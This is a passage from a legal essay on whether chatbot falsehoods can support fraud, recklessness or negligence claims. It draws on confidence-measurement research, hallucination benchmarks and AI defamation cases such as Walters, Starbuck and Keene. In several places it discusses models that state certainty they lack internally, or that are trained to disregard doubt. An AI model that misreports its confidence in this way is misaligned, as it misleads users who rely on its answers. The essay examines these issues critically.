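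*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), a paper from the company Lexsi Labs, proposes that developers build models to produce unalterable logs linking each decision to the internal pathways behind it, so that outside auditors could check them. It concedes that the tools and expertise for this do not yet exist at scale, and warns of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts of a model's workings that do not hold up under scrutiny. Developers could start more simply by keeping the old weights and complete logs.

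A judge would still have to admit the evidence. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), American federal judges consider whether anyone has tested an expert's method, how often it errs, and whether specialists accept it. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a psychologist accused of health care fraud offered a brain-scan lie test to show that he had billed in good faith. A federal appeals court upheld the decision to exclude it, partly because nobody knew how often the method was wrong outside the laboratory. A probe would face the same objection until someone measured how often it erred on honest mistakes. Another problem in *Semrau* was that the psychologist had taken the test privately, without the prosecution's knowledge. A probe could more easily avoid this problem, because both sides' experts can run the same transcript through the same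 weights as often as they like, if the developer has kept the weights and the court orders it to share them.

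## Recklessness and negligence when the model's belief is uncertain

A customer who cannot prove that the fund's chatbot knew its answer was false could still try to prove recklessness or negligence. Recklessness requires awareness of a serious risk, while negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care. Neither depends on a settled belief, so both seem to avoid the need to decide what a language model believes.

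### Serious doubts

The leading American case on how much doubt makes a speaker reckless is the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). In 1962 St. Amant, a candidate for public office in Louisiana, read on television answers that a union member, Albin, had given him. One answer falsely implied that money had passed between the head of the union local and a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson, who sued. Louisiana's Supreme Court found St. Amant reckless because he had no personal knowledge of Thompson, relied only on Albin's affidavit and checked with nobody at the union office.

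The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Thompson was a public official, so he had to prove actual malice. To prove it through recklessness, he needed evidence that St. Amant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about what he broadcast. It did not matter whether a prudent person would have checked first. The Court conceded that this might seem to put "a premium on ignorance", since a publisher who never inquires may never come to doubt. It adopted the rule anyway because a stricter one would make people censor themselves on public business. Justice Fortas dissented, arguing that St. Amant had a duty to check.

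A defendant cannot win just by claiming good faith, because jurors may infer doubt from the circumstances. The Court's examples include a story the defendant made up, a story so improbable that only a reckless person would circulate it, and a story from an informant whom there are obvious reasons to distrust.

The first example fits hallucinations, such as invented court cases, less well than it seems to. Fabrication is evidence of doubt in people because they know when they are making up a story. A language model produces true and false answers by the same process, so its fabrications are weaker evidence of doubt, at least until someone shows that they come with lower confidence.

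The objection about ignorance is stronger for software. A publisher can only avoid asking questions, but a developer might train a model that never registers doubt, and under a subjective test that model could never be reckless. The Court tolerated ignorance to protect debate about public officials, and that is a weak reason to tolerate it in a chatbot that quotes charges.

### Measuring a model's confidence

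To apply this test to a model, a court would need evidence of doubt about one particular statement. Researchers measure something similar, called confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an answer is to be correct. A model is *calibrated* if these numbers match its record, so that 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct:

P(correct, given confidence c) = c

Researchers usually measure miscalibration by sorting answers into bands by confidence, finding the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for bands with more answers. If a model's stated confidence is 90% on each of 100 answers and 70 are right, the gap is 20 points. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a training method meant to improve calibration. With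 one way of measuring confidence, the average gap fell from 18 points to 10 on the kinds of questions used in training, and from 31 to 18 on other kinds, which probably include questions about one fund's charges.

A perfectly calibrated model can be as confident in its false answers as in its true ones. This happens, for example, if it assigns every answer a confidence of 0.7 and gets 70% of them right. A court needs a measure that is lower when the model is wrong.

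*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 ways of measuring confidence into three families. The first uses *token probabilities*, the probabilities the model assigns to fragments of text as it writes. Suppose the chatbot writes "Withdrawals are free" as three fragments with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.6. Multiplying them gives 0.51 for the whole sentence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists alternatives that can give different figures for the same sentence. For example, adjusting for length gives 0.80 here, and using only the fragment that matters, "free", gives 0.6.

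The second family uses *repeated sampling*. A researcher asks the same question many times and counts how often the answers agree. This approach assumes that a confident model gives stable answers, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) explains. If 12 of 20 answers are "free", the confidence is 0.6.

The third is *stated confidence*, what the model writes when asked how sure it is. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) points out that this works even when outsiders cannot see the token probabilities, so the customer could try it from the chat window. A related method shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses the probability that the next token is "True" as the result, regardless of what the model then writes.

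### Why the measures disagree

Token probabilities reflect wording as well as facts. A model may put all its probability on answers that mean there is no charge, but split it between "free", "at no cost" and "not subject to a fee", which makes the model look uncertain. Comparing repeated samples by meaning avoids this problem, but a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of confidence on 100 trivia questions. One of the two models tested made nine errors, and in four of them every extra sample supported the wrong answer. The same happened in two of the other model's eight errors. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement between samples did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 against 0.765 and 0.790. But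 when the researchers asked about the same answers in equivalent words, stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

Other results are less favourable to stated confidence, which is itself generated text. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. It also cites a finding that the confidence a model states and the signal that tracks its accuracy lie in separate directions in its internal activity. A model could therefore contain information about its own unreliability that its answer does not reflect. Studies disagree on how the measures rank, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that the ranking can depend on how researchers make the comparison, even when the answers are identical.

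When a model reasons before answering, its confidence across runs can differ from its confidence within a single run. Suppose that half of the chatbot's runs reason their way to "free" and half to "4%". Repeated sampling gives a confidence of 0.5, but once a run has concluded that withdrawals are free, the probability that it will write "free" may be close to 1. Smolin and Wilder's finding that much of the variation in a model's probability estimates came from the particular stretch of reasoning suggests that this is realistic. *St. Amant* concerns the doubts a speaker had when speaking. Variation between runs shows that the chatbot could easily have given another answer, but the run that the customer saw may have contained no doubt.

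### How often models guess

If a model often guesses when it does not know, a lawyer might argue that it was probably guessing about the 4% charge. There are good figures on guessing from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Its test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe, puts difficult factual questions to a model without documents or search tools. The instructions say to answer only if confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. The firm then calculates

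hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Questions the model got right do not count. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics and runs once per model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The results from autumn 2026 range from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gives rates of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

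These percentages are shares of the questions not answered correctly, rather than of all answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the 3,000 questions correctly, leaving about 1,260. It gave wrong answers to 11% of those, or about 140 questions.

The formula counts every wrong answer, including confident mistakes, although the firm describes the rate as a tendency to guess. The test does not record how sure the model was, so a model with a rate of 59% may have seriously doubted most of its wrong answers or none of them. Even a true guessing rate would describe only a habit. Knowing that a clerk bluffs on 59% of the questions she cannot answer does not show that she was unable to answer a particular one, and the fund's chatbot, unlike the models in the test, may have had a price list to read. The figures are better evidence about the fund's choice of model than about the chatbot's state when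 it wrote "free".

They also reflect choices in training. Citing work by Kalai and colleagues, Jackson and colleagues blame persistent hallucination on tests that reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer costs nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs k points, the average is p − k(1 − p), and guessing pays only when

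p > k / (k + 1)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, as in the firm's own index, a model scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A customer deciding what to do with $50,000 would want better odds. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%. A developer that trains on such scores in effect decides how much doubt the model will disregard, so evidence about the penalty could matter in a claim against the developer, even if nobody can tell what the model was uncertain about in a particular conversation.

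### Whether the chatbot was reckless

Variant C, where the chatbot wrote "definitely" although its internal probabilities were split, is the strongest case for finding recklessness. Suppose the split was 55% for no fee and 45% for a fee. A 45% risk of being wrong is substantial, and the second limb of section 526 covers claiming certainty without having it.

The customer would still need to show that the split reflected doubt about the charge, since it could instead reflect uncertainty about phrasing or about which of the fund's accounts she meant. She would also need evidence that the split functioned as doubt. To test this using Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, an expert could rerun the conversation with an added instruction to answer only if confident, or with a bet on the answer. If the chatbot then declined or hedged, its uncertainty could influence what it did, and it had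 written "definitely" in spite of that uncertainty. On a functional view, that is close to conscious disregard of a risk. If it still wrote "definitely", as it did about everything else, the word would not indicate its confidence, and the split might be something the expert could measure but the chatbot did not use.

No court has said what level of confidence amounts to serious doubt, and judges may resist naming one. Rane recounts *McCullough v. State* (1983), in which a Nevada trial judge told jurors that proof beyond a reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The state's Supreme Court reversed because it regarded reasonable doubt as inherently qualitative. That case was about how sure jurors must be of guilt, but judges would probably be similarly reluctant to accept an expert's testimony that recklessness begins at a confidence level of 0.6.

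In Variant B, where the answer depends on the wording, repeated sampling could easily mislead a court. If the expert asks "Are withdrawals free?" 20 times, the chatbot may say "yes" every time and appear confident. If the expert mixes in "What is the withdrawal fee?", it would look uncertain. Neither result shows that the chatbot doubted its answer to this customer. It would be better for the expert to take the original conversation and ask the chatbot, immediately after the false answer, whether that answer was true. A low probability for "True" would be some evidence of doubt at the time, but the new question might also prompt the chatbot to retrieve a fact it had not been using.

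The chatbot in Variant D, which read an old price list, resembles St. Amant himself because it relied on one source and did not check it. The Court held that failing to investigate does not by itself establish bad faith. All three measures would probably show high confidence, so the customer would have to find an obvious reason for doubt in the document, such as an expiry date that had passed. Jurors could infer that a human clerk noticed the date and had doubts, while for a model, an expert could remove the date and see whether confidence rose. If it did not, the date had not caused any doubt that the chatbot could have disregarded.

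### Whose reasonableness

A customer claiming negligence does not have to prove any doubt. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), as Rane tells it, a man built a haystack at the edge of his land and said he would chance it when his neighbour repeatedly warned him about fire. After it burned down the neighbour's property, he argued that he had not been intelligent enough to see the danger. The court held him to the standard of a reasonable person. By the same logic, it is no defence that a chatbot has no beliefs or that chatbots are erratic.

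The court still has to decide what kind of reasonable person, or thing, to compare the chatbot with. Rane proposes a human doing the same job, so the fund's chatbot would have to be at least as careful as a reasonable clerk. Rane treats this as a minimum and would add restrictions where the stakes are high, as in policing. Rane also thinks researchers pay too much attention to the number of mistakes a system makes and too little to the kind. A reasonable mistake is one that people can understand, work around and stop from doing too much damage.

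The two criteria can conflict. A clerk might misstate charges in 3 conversations out of 100, usually by confusing two funds, while a chatbot does so in 1 out of 100, by inventing a "loyalty window" during which withdrawals are free. The chatbot makes fewer mistakes, but no clerk would make that one. There is good reason to count the invention as worse, because customers know to check which fund a clerk is talking about but have no reason to suspect that a policy is imaginary. However, treating every inhuman error as automatically negligent would make the fund strictly liable for those errors, no matter how careful it was. The human standard can also be too lenient. A busy clerk might reasonably overlook a charge on page 180 of a prospectus, but the same oversight is harder to excuse in a program that can read the whole document in seconds.

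Comparing the chatbot with similar models would deal with both problems but create others. Hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%, so the industry has no common practice to measure against. An average would not be a suitable standard either, because, as Rane notes, the reasonable person is not the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. The standard would also change quickly. On the older version of its test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, so a chatbot that was typical of one generation could look careless compared with the next.

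The rates also do not improve steadily as models become more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher rate than GPT-6 Astra on the current test, and Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher rate than Gemini 4 Argon, although its share of correct answers is 10 percentage points higher. A court would have to choose a date for the comparison and decide whether a model that answers more questions correctly but guesses more is the more reasonable one. Jurors can use their own experience to judge human conduct, but they could not rely on it for this decision. Even the standard for human conduct depends on where people live. Rane gives the example of an anti-poaching system, built in an American laboratory, that mistakes an African farmer protecting livestock for a poacher.

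The third and most workable option is to judge the developer and the deployer by what a reasonable company in their position would have done. A model is not a legal person, so it cannot owe anyone a duty of care, and courts have long experience of judging companies' precautions. The fund could have tested the chatbot on common questions, kept its documents current, and chosen a model that expresses uncertainty more readily. The other two comparisons are still useful as evidence, because an error that a clerk would not have made, or that similar models avoid, may mean that someone skipped a precaution.

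### What negligence still asks about knowledge

Supporters of negligence are right that it requires no finding about the model's mind. It still depends on what people knew or should have found out, because they have a duty to guard only against harm they could reasonably foresee.

Courts do not require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), another of Rane's cases, a man was cleaning a company's coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted gas heater. A rat ran out of one machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The company was liable even though nobody could have predicted the rat's role, because an explosion was the kind of accident to expect when using gasoline near a lighted heater. Rane applies this to AI by treating erratic behaviour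 as a foreseeable risk. The fund could therefore be liable without having foreseen that a leading question would produce the wrong answer.

Whether an accident was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court defines the kind of accident. Any company that uses a language model can foresee that it will sometimes say something false, and could avoid that risk entirely only by not using one. But perhaps only someone who has tested the question could foresee that the chatbot will deny the 4% charge when a customer asks whether withdrawals are free. The rat case suggests a definition between these two, such as false answers about charges. A fund that gives customers a chatbot should expect questions about charges and know that models get facts wrong.

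American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a comparison of costs. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the fund's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a year about withdrawals, and each answer has a 1% chance of causing a $2,000 loss. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so the fund should pay $5,000 for software that checks each answer against the price list. But P, the probability of a loss, has to be what a reasonable fund would have estimated beforehand, so the defendant's knowledge still matters. A fund that had received complaints about wrong answers should have estimated a higher P than a fund whose tests had found no errors.

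Negligence is much easier for the customer to prove than scienter. The relevant knowledge is that of people at a company, who leave emails and test reports, and it concerns a general risk rather than one sentence in one conversation. Actual knowledge is not required. A fund that never tested its chatbot cannot defend itself by saying it did not know the error rate, because failing to test may itself be careless. Negligence therefore removes most of the reward for ignorance that troubled the critics of *St. Amant*. Published hallucination rates also become useful as evidence, since a fund that chose a model with a rate of 59% could have read about the risk. However, a finding of negligence does not establish that anyone deceived the customer, and the limits on negligence claims for purely financial loss may still prevent her from recovering.

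Under these principles, Variant B supports a strong negligence claim. Asking about the charge in two different ways would have exposed the contradiction within a minute, and the charge is one of the first things a customer would ask about. In Variant C, a reasonable clerk who was unsure would have checked the price list or admitted the doubt. The fund could have set up the chatbot to do the same, and the developer may share the blame if it trained the model to sound certain regardless of its internal probabilities.

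Variant D most clearly separates the chatbot's fault from the company's. A clerk who read from the official list would have taken reasonable care, and so would almost any model. The developer has done nothing obviously wrong, since its product accurately reported the document it received. But the fund introduced the 4% charge itself, so it knew the old list was out of date and should have foreseen that a chatbot using it would tell customers that withdrawals were free.

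## Court cases that look for knowledge inside the company

Since 2023, several people have sued AI companies in the United States over false things that chatbots wrote about them. These are defamation claims, which are brought by the person the statement was about, whereas misrepresentation claims are brought by the person who believed it. But a public figure who sues for defamation must prove actual malice, which is similar enough to scienter that these cases are a fair guide to how a court might treat the fund's chatbot. In the main rulings so far, judges have looked for a person at the company who knew the statement was false, and have not tried to work out what the model believed.

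### Knowing that a model makes mistakes

*Walters v. OpenAI* reached a judgment on the evidence in a Georgia trial court in May 2025. Mark Walters hosts two syndicated radio programmes and campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that said Walters was accused of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, doubted the answer and knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made it up.

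According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the court at first refused to dismiss the claim and gave no reasons. After the two sides gathered evidence, Judge Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Inforrm, a media-law blog, lists three independent grounds for the ruling. First, a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things and had seen repeated warnings about it. Second, Walters could not show fault. Third, Walters had no damages to recover, because he had conceded that he suffered no actual loss. Either the first or the third ground would have been enough to end the case, so the findings on fault were not strictly necessary.

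Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this argument would impose strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every mistake no matter how much care it took. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, but he had none. He also did not rebut expert testimony that OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucination led the industry.

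He used much the same argument for actual malice, adding that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool. AEI, a think tank, quotes Cason's finding that there was "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. On this reasoning, someone at the company must have knowledge about the specific answer, and a general awareness that the product makes errors is not enough.

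Cason also gave a second reason for the same result. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's summary, she reasoned that Walters could not prove actual malice, the more demanding standard, when he had failed to prove ordinary negligence. That reasoning holds on Walters's evidence, but it would be a poor general rule because actual malice depends on what somebody knew. A company with excellent procedures can still employ a person who knows that a particular statement is false and leaves it up. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, similarly reads the order as implying that taking steps against hallucination rules out actual malice altogether. If Cason meant that, she went too far. The post also warns against drawing much from so weak a case.

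### Who has to know

Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 answers its AI products gave between 14 August and 17 October. According to those answers, women had accused him of rape, he had a criminal record, he had joined the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says that all of this, including the supporting sources, was made up. Google has not argued that any of it is true. Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the claim in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026.

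Adams ruled on the pleadings, so she had to take Starbuck's allegations as true and made no finding about what Google did or knew. Delaware's test is whether he could conceivably win, while federal courts ask whether success is plausible. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026), a recorded discussion between two law professors, treats Delaware's rules as unusually permissive. Google accepted, for this motion only, that an AI system's output can be defamatory. No later ruling in the case had been found by early December 2026.

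The opinion is more useful on whose state of mind counts. Adams applied a rule that the Delaware Supreme Court stated in *Page v. Oath* (2022). When the defendant is an institution, the plaintiff must show that the person or people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, not just that the company as a whole did.

At a newspaper those people are easy to identify, because a reporter wrote the article and an editor approved it. Nobody at Google wrote or approved the sentence about the man's leg. Google argued that Starbuck's warnings had gone to its legal department and not to the engineers in charge of the model's output. Adams found very little case law on how the rule works when software produces the statement. She observed that building and running such a tool is "certainly a team effort", and she would not assume that the lawyers were outside the team. Starbuck will eventually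 have to name someone who could have changed the answers, and show what that person had read and when. (Whether he could instead add together what several employees each knew is a question about companies generally.)

The rule in *Page* assumes that the company has at least one person whose state of mind can be examined. Less than two weeks before the ruling, Delaware officials proposed a new kind of legal entity that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously (Claims Journal, 2026). A plaintiff who sued such a firm might find no such person, and *Page* would then protect the firm however many false statements it published.

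### Complaints that came first

Starbuck's strongest allegations concern what he told Google beforehand. In December 2023 he found that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He later sent written complaints that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 answers in the lawsuit came two days later.

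Adams accepted that the complaints could support an inference of actual malice, for example if the letters identified the statements at issue and reached the people responsible, who could have acted but did not. All of that remains to be proved. Neither side had given the court the letters, so she did not know which falsehoods they mentioned. The posts from 2023 and 2024 are weaker evidence because they concerned other falsehoods and an older product, Bard. But Google later combined Bard with Gemini, and Adams declined to disregard the posts.

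She was less persuasive when she counted the fictitious sources as evidence of malice, because software invented them and the state of mind in question is that of a Google employee who may never have seen them.

The record of complaints is clearer in *Keene v. Google*, a case in federal court in Illinois. James Keene, whose memoir became the television series *Black Bird*, went to prison on a drugs charge and helped the FBI gather evidence there against a suspected serial killer. According to Keene, in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. They cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such claim. He complained three times, and each time, he says, Google apologised and blamed its AI. On 14 September 2026 Judge Durkin let the claim proceed on three of four Overviews, according to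 Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). Google relied on *Walters*, but Durkin thought that someone who types a name into a search engine differs from a journalist who has seen ChatGPT make things up.

Keene filed an amended complaint a month later. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he counts as a limited public figure and must therefore prove actual malice. One of the original Overviews, from June 2025, had described him as serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. He now alleges that an Overview repeated this on 15 June 2026, almost a year after his last complaint. If he can prove that, there is strong evidence that Google knew the statement was false. He had already complained about the false statements, anyone at Google could have checked this one against the cited page in a minute, and the apology suggests that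 somebody there accepted it was wrong.

Knowledge is harder to show for Keene's newer examples. In September 2026 an Overview allegedly called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene denies ever being a kingpin, but he did plead guilty to conspiring to distribute drugs. An apology about the murders does not show that Google also knew this description was false, so the court may have to consider each statement separately.

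Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google on 11 March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Customers had begun cancelling contracts in late 2024. Some said they had learned from Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. The company's executives found the claim in AI-written search results and tried and failed to correct it with Google's tools, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025).

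The reported argument since then has been about which court should hear the case. It moved from state to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked for it to go back. That request was still pending when Haynes Boone surveyed these cases, and no ruling on Google's state of mind has surfaced. The company may not need one. If the court treats it as a private figure, it will probably have to prove only negligence to recover for the cancelled contracts, and cancelled contracts are the kind of loss that Walters never had. (In Munich, too, two publishers sued after Google left false AI Overviews uncorrected despite a cease-and-desist letter, according to ASIS International (2026).)

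### General and specific knowledge

The law professor Eugene Volokh discusses liability after notice in *Large Libel Models?* and applies the idea to Starbuck's claim in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). He explains that the relevant state of mind is the company's, not the AI's. Google might meet the mental-state requirement if it kept publishing the statements after its executives and lawyers actually knew they were false. The general fact that models hallucinate is not relevant to that question.

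In their 2023 article, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley expected many obstacles to holding companies liable for generated speech, and they thought liability would depend heavily on technical detail. But they opposed blanket immunity and urged courts to consider which designs a ruling would encourage. Under that approach, a company's general knowledge can still matter. A company that knows its model produces false accusations has a reason to build the model differently, and a court can ask whether it did, even if nobody there knew of the accusation in the lawsuit.

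A company's general knowledge that its chatbot makes false statements fits the actual malice standard badly. Suppose that a chatbot makes a million statements a month about named people, and that 1% of them are false. The company is practically certain to publish about 10,000 false statements a month, but its best estimate for any one statement is that it is 99% likely to be true. It knows that some statements are false without knowing which. A newspaper editor is in the same position at the start of each year, and few people would call every error in the paper reckless for that reason.

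The comparison with the editor is also the weakest part of the argument. An editor reads each article before publication and may come to doubt it, but an AI company's product has no such stage. It seems odd that a company could avoid liability for publishing statements it doubts by removing the stage at which someone might doubt them. But this is an objection to the product's design, and *Walters* allows a plaintiff to pursue it as negligence with evidence of what a careful company would have done. *St. Amant* requires serious doubts about the statement, and the lack of a review stage does not show that anyone at the company had them.

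The rulings have not explored a kind of knowledge that falls between these two, which is knowing how often the model gives false answers to a particular type of question. Riehl asked about a lawsuit filed after the cutoff date of ChatGPT's training data, and ChatGPT had told him that it could not provide what he wanted. Suppose OpenAI's own tests had shown that the model invents a document's contents 80% of the time in this situation. Somebody at OpenAI could then have known, before Riehl typed anything, that an answer like the one he got would probably be false. Walters produced no evidence of this kind. A better-prepared plaintiff would ask for the company's error rates on the type of question that produced the statement, since the overall rate is a poor guide to the rate for that type.

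Repeated complaints can give a company the same intermediate knowledge about a person. Google cannot tell from a letter about an invented sexual assault that Gemini will later invent a shooting. But after enough letters, somebody at Google should realise that any crime Gemini attributes to Starbuck is probably imaginary. Under the wording in *Walters*, that could be enough, even for an accusation that no letter had mentioned.

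### What a complaint proves

A complaint does not prove that a statement was false. American courts have long held that a bare denial from the subject of a news story does not prove that the newspaper had serious doubts, since people also deny true accusations. Without that rule, people could suppress true stories by having a lawyer send a denial. The same danger exists with chatbots, which also repeat many true, unflattering facts about powerful people.

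However, a newspaper that receives a denial normally has its own sources to weigh against it. When a model has invented a lawsuit, an employee can quickly look for the lawsuit and will find nothing. The company then has much better reason to doubt the model's accusation than a newspaper with two named witnesses would have. A complaint therefore carries the most weight when it quotes the statement and points to something the company can verify, such as the Wikipedia page that the Overviews about Keene cited, and much less when it consists only of "Your AI is defaming me."

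Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required this in a complaint, but the point will matter at trial. A developer cannot delete a sentence from a language model the way a website can delete a page. Retraining may remove one false statement but leave others or produce new ones. The developer can filter the model's output to block criminal allegations about a named person, or block the product from answering questions about that person. Both remedies are crude, and a filter on a common name would also block true information about other people who share it. If these are the only remedies, the question is whether the people responsible considered them and decided to keep publishing.

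Google's warnings that its AI may make mistakes do little to rebut malice here, though Google told Adams that they negate an inference of it. The warnings may well affect what a reasonable reader believes, and they show some care about errors generally. But if an employee knows that Keene is not in prison, a notice that AI Overviews "may include mistakes" does not change that knowledge.

The same reasoning applies to the fund. The first customer who loses $2,000 because the chatbot said withdrawals were free probably has only a negligence claim, and a difficult one. Suppose she sends the fund a screenshot, and the manager who runs the chatbot apologises but changes nothing. If the chatbot gives the next customer the same answer, he can point to a person who knew it was false, could have stopped it, and left it in place for customers to rely on. That begins to look like fraud, without a court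 having to decide what the chatbot believed.

### A chatbot's account of itself

Starbuck also offered the court, as evidence, what his complaint calls admissions by Google's AI, which it produced when he questioned it about its answers. According to these admissions, the AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users because of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes another answer, which described Gemini as having a "dangerous tendency to fabricate information" when asked about Starbuck.

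Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe that its AI constantly misrepresents the truth about him, and then to accept the AI's own statements as evidence of this. Its spokesperson told reporters that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading. Adams replied that Google was in effect asking her to assume that the AI had never told the truth. She had no evidence of what the system could do, so she would not rule out that it could review its own programming, knew that Google had engineered it to defame people like Starbuck, and reported this accurately. She called the theory sensational and left it for discovery, the stage at which each side must disclose evidence.

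Volokh had already dismissed these passages of the complaint as red herrings. In his view, statements that a defendant's AI generates about the facts or the law are neither admissions by the defendant nor evidence of what the facts or the law are.

Adams may have been right about the procedure, given how little Delaware requires of a complaint. On the substance, Volokh is much closer to the truth, though the answer depends on how the model could have got the information. It could have inferred its tendency to fabricate from the conversation, which contained the false answers and perhaps Starbuck's objections to them, but such an inference adds nothing to the transcript. The number of users is different, because a model's weights do not record how many people have read its answers. The figure's precision is no reason to trust it, since a language model can generate a seven-digit number as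 easily as a single digit. Gemini could have reported a real figure only if Google had connected it to usage records, and Starbuck can ask Google for those records directly.

The claim about motive is the least credible, because training does not normally leave a record of why anyone wanted a model to produce particular outputs. A model might have read about its developer's motives in a document or received an instruction that revealed them. But that document or instruction would be far better evidence than the model's summary of it, and Google would have it.

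Experiments on self-reports support the same conclusion. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a model sometimes admitted to hidden traits it did not have, while Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success asking models whether they had just answered truthfully. A model's report may carry some information about its last answer, but reporting on executives it has never observed is a very different task.

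An expert could easily test the confession by asking Gemini the same questions about other people, including some whose politics Google's executives presumably share and some who do not exist. If Gemini produces the same confession about an invented person, the confession is worthless as evidence. If it does so only for conservative activists, that would justify a closer look at Google's emails and training data. Likewise, if the fund's customer asks the chatbot whether the fund told it to hide the charge and it answers yes, her lawyer should request the fund's instructions rather than rely on the answer, especially if the chatbot tends to agree with whoever is asking.

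### Whether it pays not to look

*Walters* requires knowledge about a particular answer, and *Page* requires that a particular person have it. Together, these requirements seem to reward a company for not looking for false answers. If its staff search the chatbot's output for false accusations, they will find some and will then know about them. If nobody searches, a plaintiff may be unable to show that any particular person knew. A company might also keep its complaints staff, who know about the errors but cannot fix them, apart from the engineers who could. The Supreme Court accepted a similar risk in *St. Amant*, but for individual publishers, not for a machine that answers millions of people.

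The first limit on this strategy is notice, because a victim can tell the company what it avoided learning. But the victim has to know about the chatbot's answer, which may appear on one screen and vanish, unlike a newspaper article that all readers see. Wolf River found out from customers who had already left. Starbuck heard about one answer from a woman whose mothers' group had been deciding whether to support his business causes. Many people will never learn why a job offer or a contract disappeared. The company must also receive the complaint, and Wolf River's experience with Google's correction tools suggests that a letter to the legal department is safer.

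In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper that had not interviewed the key witness or listened to a tape that could have confirmed or refuted its story. The Court held that purposeful avoidance of the truth can show actual malice, but that failure to investigate alone cannot. Under this rule, a company that deleted complaints unread would be at serious risk. A company that had never built a system for finding false accusations would probably be safe, unless an email showed that it had decided not to build one in order to stay ignorant.

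The duty to take reasonable care helps plaintiffs more, if they can rely on it. A company that never tested its chatbot cannot use ignorance as an excuse, and OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors were a large part of its defence in *Walters*. AEI's commentary concludes that the ruling encourages every developer to reduce falsehoods. Eric Goldman's blog is more sceptical about the standard. A court that compares a market leader with industry practice may be comparing the company with itself, and smaller companies may struggle to match its practices.

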